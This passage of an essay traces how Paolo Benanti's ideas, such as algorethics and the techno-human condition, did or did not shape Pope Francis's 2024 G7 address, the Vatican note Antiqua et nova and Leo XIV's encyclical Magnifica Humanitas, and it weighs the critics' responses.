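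The demand for human control also had several possible sources. The volume containing Benanti's chapter opens with a joint statement by scholars who advise a Vatican-linked foundation for dialogue with non-believers. They recalled the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning against handing human powers of choice and control to machines, and called for "controllo umano significativo", or meaningful human control. Francis also asked for "controllo significativo", but the expression was already common in debates on autonomous weapons. The contrast between choosing and deciding fits Benanti's concerns but cannot be shown to come from him.

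### Shared principles in place of a ranking of values

Francis returned to algorethics, which he now described as the "ethical moderation of algorithms". The English text introduces the term with "that I call", and the Italian with words that mean "that I have called". From either version, a listener could think the term was the Pope's own. In his note, he cited his own addresses of 2019 and 2020 for the term, which Benanti had used first.

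Francis made a new argument for algorethics in the address. He acknowledged that cultures rank values differently and may never agree on a single ranking, but said people can still find "shared principles" for resolving particular dilemmas. For example, two governments might disagree about whether privacy matters more than public safety, yet both accept that a person refused asylum by an automated system should get an explanation and a chance to appeal.

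This is how the Rome Call works, and it is quite different from Benanti's early plan to translate values for machines. The scholars in Caporale and Palazzani's volume had also asked how a pluralist society could reach ethical common ground, and called the problem unsolved. Francis had already spoken of "un'etica condivisa", a shared ethics, in his January 2023 address, when he thanked the Academy for Life and the Rome Call's foundation for promoting it (Holy See, 2023). The idea therefore probably came to the G7 from the Rome Call, which Benanti helped create.

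### The comparison in *Think:Act*

The box beside Heuer's interview in *Think:Act*, the magazine of the consultancy Roland Berger, describes Benanti's ideas as having "found their way into" the speech. Its four pairs of quotations differ greatly in value:

- **Human dignity.** Both men appeal to it, but the idea is too common to count as evidence of influence.
- **The idea of the human being.** Benanti describes a deep change in how people conceive of reality and themselves, while Francis laments that the West is losing the concept of the person. These are different claims. The Pontifical Academy for Life had already put something like Benanti's into the Rome Call, and Francis was drawing on *Dignitas infinita*, the doctrine office's declaration on human dignity of April 2024.
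- **The techno-human condition.** This pair is distinctive, and Benanti's book and 2023 talk supply the dates that the magazine omits.
- **Algorethics.** The word is distinctive but the ideas diverge. Benanti wants to turn moral value into "something calculable". Francis says that an ethical decision considers values and duties as well as outcomes, and the magazine has joined this to a sentence about the Rome Call from another paragraph.

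Francis did not read aloud the sentence in the second pair or the second half of his quotation in the fourth. The box is good evidence of Benanti's influence on Francis's use of the phrase "techno-human condition", but it adds little about "algorethics", a term Francis had been using since 2019.

### What came from Francis and the Vatican

At the G7, Francis asked governments to eventually ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, introducing the request with "allow me to insist". "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. This went further than his peace message, which had asked for human oversight of these weapons. The Holy See's diplomats had argued against them at the UN in Geneva since at least 2014. According to Lombardo and Bresolin (2024), Francis also told leaders in his private meetings that war is always a defeat.

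The warning about the technocratic paradigm comes from *Laudato si'*. Francis feared that AI would limit people's view of the world to what numbers can express and exclude other forms of truth. He had also used the contrast between a "throwaway culture" and a "culture of encounter" for years.

Francis's closing appeal for "healthy politics" consists largely of quotations from *Fratelli tutti*, some of which quote *Laudato si'* in turn. He argued that only good politics can bring different sectors and kinds of knowledge together for long-term reform, and that governments must therefore create the conditions in which people can use AI well. He added more to his script here than anywhere else in the speech. He recalled that a pope had called politics the highest form of charity, and he recommended Robert Hugh Benson's 1907 novel *Lord of the World* for its picture of a uniform future without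 politics, as he had to journalists in 2015. These asides are among the few words in the speech that are certainly his own, and they concern politics and uniformity, not the philosophy of tools.

### The technical passages

The longest cut from the spoken version was the section on AI's "basic mechanism". Francis discussed software there that helps judges predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and warned that an unpaid parking fine from years earlier could count against someone who has since changed. He also wrote that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts". In his account, it finds existing ideas, presents them in an appealing form, and treats those it finds more often as more valid. He therefore preferred to call generative AI "reinforcing".

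Cinzia Caporale, rather than Benanti, wrote the closest precedent for this passage. In her introduction to the 2023 volume, she wrote that ChatGPT statistically recombines what it finds on the web without distinguishing experts from everyone else, and so makes ideas with no solid basis appear logical. Benanti contributed to the volume and could have passed the argument on.

The description was already inaccurate in 2024. A language model calculates each next word from patterns learned in training, so it does not need to look up passages and rearrange them, and it can produce arguments that nobody has written before. Six months before the speech, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote short programs while an automatic evaluator scored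 them and returned the best ones for improvement. One task was to find large cap sets, collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger cap set than any that mathematicians had known, which it could not have done by only repeating existing material.

Francis's worry about schools is still valid after this correction, because a student who hands in a machine's essay has not done the thinking, however original the essay is. His argument about decisions is also unaffected, because it depends on who should be responsible for a choice, not on how inventive the machine is.

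The technical section also gives some reason to doubt that Benanti wrote all of it. To explain an algorithm, Francis used a fixed rule: if X is greater than Y, multiply them; otherwise, divide. In his 2023 chapter, Benanti explained that since about 2010 researchers have mostly stopped writing such rules and have let computers find correlations in large amounts of data. But Francis mentioned self-learning elsewhere in the section, so the drafter may have known about this change and wanted an easy example for heads of government.

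### Critics and Benanti's response

Some Italian Catholic commentators thought the speech too technical for a pope. Il Sussidiario's *E intelligenza artificiale, la realtà “vera” è quella delle domande sulla vita* argued that someone else with technical knowledge had clearly written large parts of it. The article named nobody and based this claim on Francis's not being a technician. The claim is probably right, since other people usually write the first drafts of papal speeches, but for the same reason it is little evidence of Benanti's involvement. The article also praised the passage on deciding and complained that Francis never spoke of conscience. He did not use the word, but he cited the paragraph on conscience in *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church in the modern world.

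In *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa*, published in the Catholic daily *La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana*, Stefano Fontana (2024) called the speech a missed opportunity because he thought its ethics rested on consensus without a foundation. He wanted Francis to appeal to natural law, the Catholic doctrine that human reason can recognise moral norms that bind everyone. He also wrote that Francis never mentioned God, but both versions of the speech begin with God's gift of his Spirit. Fontana was right that Francis made no explicit appeal to natural law, and in the passage on shared principles Francis did not explain why they should bind a government that rejects them.

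That passage is the closest to the Rome Call, and Benanti had defended its approach in *La Croix*. He said Christians should show how algorithms shift power without limiting themselves to a purely Christian argument. When he discussed AI with Muslims and Jews, he felt that they spoke the same language. This was a reasonable way to address governments with different traditions, but Fontana was right that it left the hardest question open.

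The day after the speech, Benanti (2024) wrote about it in *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper. He stressed its "deep continuity" with the whole pontificate, from Francis's 2013 visit to Lampedusa, the island where many migrants land, through *Laudato si'* to AI. He presented the techno-human condition as the view of technology behind the Pope's interest in AI. He even summarised the argument against human deficiency, which Francis had not read aloud, but did not mention his own book or any part in preparing the speech. Benanti might have written this as a consultor who had worked on the text and owed the Vatican discretion, or as a commentator who was pleased to find his ideas in it.

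## "Antiqua et nova" and Vatican teaching since 2025

Seven months after the G7 summit, the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a text on AI much longer than either of Francis's. Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025, and the doctrine office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education released it on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. It has 117 numbered paragraphs and 215 footnotes. Cardinals Fernández and Tolentino de Mendonça signed it with the secretaries of their offices, Armando Matteo for doctrine and Bishop Paul Tighe for culture.

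"Antiqua et nova" shows fewer signs of Benanti's influence than the peace message or the G7 address, although it came partly from the office he advised.

### What the dicasteries mean by intelligence

News coverage of *Antiqua et nova* concentrated on its calls for regulation, but much of the note is about what a human being is, as *Commonweal* pointed out. The two Vatican dicasteries that issued it begin with an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". AI researchers generally use the word for a function, the ability to produce the right responses. Under the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human being's. The dicasteries object that this test ignores how the machine arrives at its responses, and that human intelligence belongs to the whole person.

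*Antiqua et nova* takes its account of human intelligence mainly from Aquinas, who distinguished two ways it works. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio* is the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. Both need a body, because people normally come to know things through their senses. People also learn with and from one another, and they want to know what is true even when the knowledge has no use. According to the document, this desire ultimately leads to God.

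In the dicasteries' view, AI performs tasks but does not think, because it works by computation on data, without a living body or a personal history. If a chatbot and a friend write the same letter of condolence, they have done equally well by the functional standard, but by the dicasteries' standard only the friend has used intelligence, because she knows what a death is and cares about the person she is writing to. The dicasteries conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

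No advance in AI could refute this argument, since the dicasteries add in a footnote that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". For the same reason, the argument is unlikely to persuade a functionalist, who thinks that a mind is defined by what it does. The dicasteries mainly reply that functionalism leads people to value one another by the work they can perform, which endangers the unborn, the unconscious and the old. That is a good reason not to base human dignity on ability, but it does not prove that a machine cannot think, since someone could accept that every person has equal dignity and still call a machine intelligent.

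Some of the supporting claims in "Antiqua et nova" are about the technology and can go out of date. "Antiqua et nova" says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" and lists answering questions among the limited functions of "narrow" AI. That label already fit the general-purpose chatbots of January 2025 poorly, since a single model could translate, write programs and discuss ethics.

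### Responsibility, work and war

The ethical half of the note is more about who can be held accountable than about whether machines think. The dicasteries argue that only a person can be a moral agent, because only a person has freedom and a conscience. People, including the users who act on a system's results, must therefore be responsible at every stage for decisions made with AI. The dicasteries concede that assigning responsibility is difficult in practice, because nobody can fully trace how a deep neural network reaches its output. They ask for accountability procedures that still work when the harm appears only years later.

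On work, "Antiqua et nova" warns that AI often makes employees adapt to the speed of machines, and can deskill them and put them under automated surveillance. It says AI should assist human judgment, not replace it. Because it holds that a person's worth does not depend on economic output, a worker whom a machine outperforms is worth no less. But it also regards work as a way for people to develop and take part in society, so paying displaced workers would make up for only part of their loss.

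On war, *Antiqua et nova* repeats Francis's call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It also takes up some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It says this danger "demands serious attention" but treats misuse by malicious people as more pressing. The warning about survival cites *Fratelli tutti* and the Second Vatican Council, but neither of Francis's two main texts on AI.

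### Citations and missing words

"Antiqua et nova" and its footnotes do not mention Benanti, the Rome Call, "algor-ethics" or the "techno-human condition". The footnotes, which the Holy See Press Office published in full, show which texts the note draws on most.

| Text | Footnotes citing it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaudium et spes* (1965) | 33 | Human nature, conscience, the common good |
| *Laudato si'* (2015) | 26 | The technocratic paradigm, the environment |
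| Peace message for 2024 | 14 | Inequality, jobs, personal data, weapons |
| G7 address (2024) | 14 | Human decisions, values built into technology, weapons |
| Message for the 2024 World Day of Social Communications | 8 | "Wisdom of the heart", false images |
| Address to the Minerva Dialogues (2023) | 7 | Dignity as a test of technology, social scoring |
| Address to the Academy for Life (2020) | 4 | Epochal change, human rights |

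"Antiqua et nova" cites the peace message and the G7 address equally often, but its main text quotes the message eleven times and the address four times. The quotations from the message include the principle that a technology must be tested against human dignity before anyone uses it, the warning that replacing workers could enrich a few and impoverish many, and the refusal to identify a person with a set of data. The quotations from the address cover the contrast between machines that choose and people who decide, the demand that no machine ever choose to kill, the call to make AI a bulwark against the technocratic paradigm, and the harm that false information does to education.

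They also quote, in a footnote, Francis's description of technology as "an arrangement of power". This and the contrast between choosing and deciding are the quotations closest to Benanti's interests, but neither can be traced to him with confidence. The note has no counterpart to the G7 passage that Benanti most clearly influenced, on tools and human deficiency. Its closest remark, in the second paragraph, is that any account of being human must include our technological abilities. Francis had argued this against Gehlen, while the dicasteries base it on the Catechism and the biblical books of Genesis and Sirach.

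"Antiqua et nova" does not use the word "algor-ethics" and does not explain the omission, though its drafters almost certainly knew the term. It quotes the 2020 address to the Academy for Life on human rights as "an important point of convergence", and the preceding sentence of that address describes algor-ethics as a bridge between the Church's principles and digital technology. Five of its fourteen footnotes to the peace message cite the message's sixth section, which also contains the word. A doctrinal office may have preferred established terms to a recent coinage, and the Rome Call was the project of another Vatican body.

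Where the note resembles the Call, it also resembles other documents. In one paragraph the dicasteries ask for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and for the safeguards of "transparency, privacy, and accountability", and a footnote there cites Francis's address to the Minerva Dialogues. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the religion and science site Inters, compares the note's ethical principles with UNESCO's guidance, a 2024 text of the UN General Assembly and the Asilomar principles of 2017. Such general demands therefore reveal little about Benanti's role.

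### The other contributors

*Antiqua et nova* draws its philosophy of mind from Aristotle, Augustine, Aquinas, Bonaventure, the Second Vatican Council and earlier popes, with some help from Pascal, Newman and Dante. It did not come from Francis's two main texts on AI, the peace message and the G7 address, and paragraphs 13 to 33, which set out the dicasteries' view of human intelligence and of AI's limits, cite neither. The quotations from Francis in those paragraphs come mostly from his writings on other subjects, such as *Dilexit nos*, his 2024 encyclical on the heart.

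*Antiqua et nova* cites few living scholars. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died in March 2024, appears in a footnote on two kinds of thinking. The philosopher Carl Mitcham appears only as co-editor of an anthology that contains an essay by Nicholas Berdyaev. The only recent academic book on AI that the dicasteries recommend is *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the AI Research Group of the culture office's own Centre for Digital Culture. Its editors, Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales, all taught at American universities.

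This group is the best-documented source for the note outside papal and Church teaching. One footnote refers readers to about a hundred pages of the book for the "anthropological and theological foundations", and another to the next hundred or so for the ethics. The note follows the same order. The book also came from one of the offices that issued the note, shortly before the note appeared, and covers the same ground. This doesn't prove that the note borrowed from the book, since the footnotes only recommend further reading and any Catholic treatment of AI might begin with human nature. Still, no comparable evidence connects the note to Benanti's books.

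The group's parent office also had its own history with AI. Dulle (2025) recounted in the Jesuit magazine *America* that Tighe represented the Vatican at the 2016 Web Summit in Lisbon, where AI was the main topic. That was two years before Benanti's talk on algorethics. Also in 2016, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the power and limits of AI, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended. In a 2024 RNS report, *The Catholic Church Wants To Have a Say*, Tighe asked "What distinguishes humans from machines?", which is the central question of the note he signed the following January.

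*Antiqua et nova* comes closest to citing Benanti in a footnote on climate change, which quotes the December 2023 interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI, to which he belonged. Several dozen experts produced the report, and the quotation is about AI tools that might help reduce emissions, which was not one of Benanti's usual subjects.

### What Benanti said about the note

In June 2024 Benanti told Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol that it was still too early to expect a solid and structured position on AI from the Church. He pointed out that nobody had heard of ChatGPT a year and a half earlier. The Vatican published such a position, "Antiqua et nova", seven months later. Its footnotes show that work on it continued in autumn 2024, since they cite a web page consulted on 21 October and a speech that Francis gave on 15 November.

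His remark suggests that he was not closely involved in the project in June. But he may have known about the note and kept quiet, as a consultor might have to, or he may have joined the work later. He might also have thought that a note from two dicasteries would not settle the matter.

Benanti wrote about *Antiqua et nova* on the opinion pages of *Avvenire* the day after its release. His article, *Il mondo dell'Intelligenza artificiale tra vecchio e nuovo* (Benanti, 2025), started from the note's title and said little about its argument. He compared the present with the years around 1500, when voyages of discovery, the Reformation and the new astronomy overturned the established order, and he quoted Hamlet's line that "the time is out of joint". He criticized the new creeds of Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk's posthumanism, and worried that AI in public administration would weaken the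 separation of powers, a subject the note does not discuss. He referred to the dicasteries in the third person and did not claim any part in their work.

A week later he discussed the note with the Spanish Catholic weekly *Alfa y Omega*, in an interview that Periódico Avenida reprinted. He explained that its warning about humanity becoming enslaved to its own work meant that people might make an idol of technology or become dependent on it, not that machines would rule. Asked what people could not delegate to AI, he cited Francis's G7 address and said that a human decision and a machine's choice were profoundly different.

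Benanti was most specific about responsibility. He said that technology used to be something each person could take or leave but has become infrastructure, which can hide who is responsible for what. In medicine, for example, a series of technical systems can come between doctor and patient, and he said that "Antiqua et nova" called for restoring the human part of such processes. This is a fair reading of the note's paragraphs on healthcare, and it fits his long-standing interest in how technology shifts power. It shows that he agreed with the note, but any informed reader could have given the same explanation.

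Some journalists saw a larger role for Benanti. Il Sussidiario's *La nota del Vaticano sull'intelligenza artificiale "in pillole"* reported that *Antiqua et nova* gave ample room to his recent work, together with the warnings of Francis and the dicasteries. The note does not use his characteristic terms, which counts against this. No published source shows that he helped to draft it. As a consultor he could have given a written opinion on a draft, but there is no testimony that he did.

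### After Francis

Francis died on 21 April 2025. Four days later, Benanti (2025) reviewed the Pope's teaching on AI in *Avvenire*. He described algorethics as a concept that Francis had introduced and made a pillar of his thinking, and he dated the Pope's first use of the word to November 2019. He did not mention that he had coined the word himself, although he had told *La Croix* so ten months earlier. He also discussed the Rome Call and the distinction between choosing and deciding, but left out *Antiqua et nova*.

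Journalists and commentators still called Benanti a papal adviser under Leo XIV. Tews (2025), in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described him in July 2025 as having advised both Francis and Leo, and Kathpress called him Leo's AI adviser in September 2026. Neither named an office or appointment. In the interview that Kathpress reported, Benanti said AI was shifting power in ways that overwhelmed democratic institutions. He gave the example of a phone whose owner has bought the hardware but only licenses the software, so the manufacturer can still decide how she uses it.

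Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It has five chapters and 245 points, as LaPresse (2026) reported, and ranks higher than anything Francis issued on the subject. In Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, Benanti called it the culmination of a path that ran from the Rome Call through *Antiqua et nova*. He said he had contributed to that path as scientific director of the Rome Call's foundation, but did not claim to have drafted either Vatican text. He considered Francis's technocratic paradigm the encyclical's central concept. He mentioned "algor-ethics" only in connection with the Rome Call, and did not mention the techno-human condition.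 If Leo had given either term an important place, Benanti would probably have said so, as he did with algorethics when he wrote about Francis.
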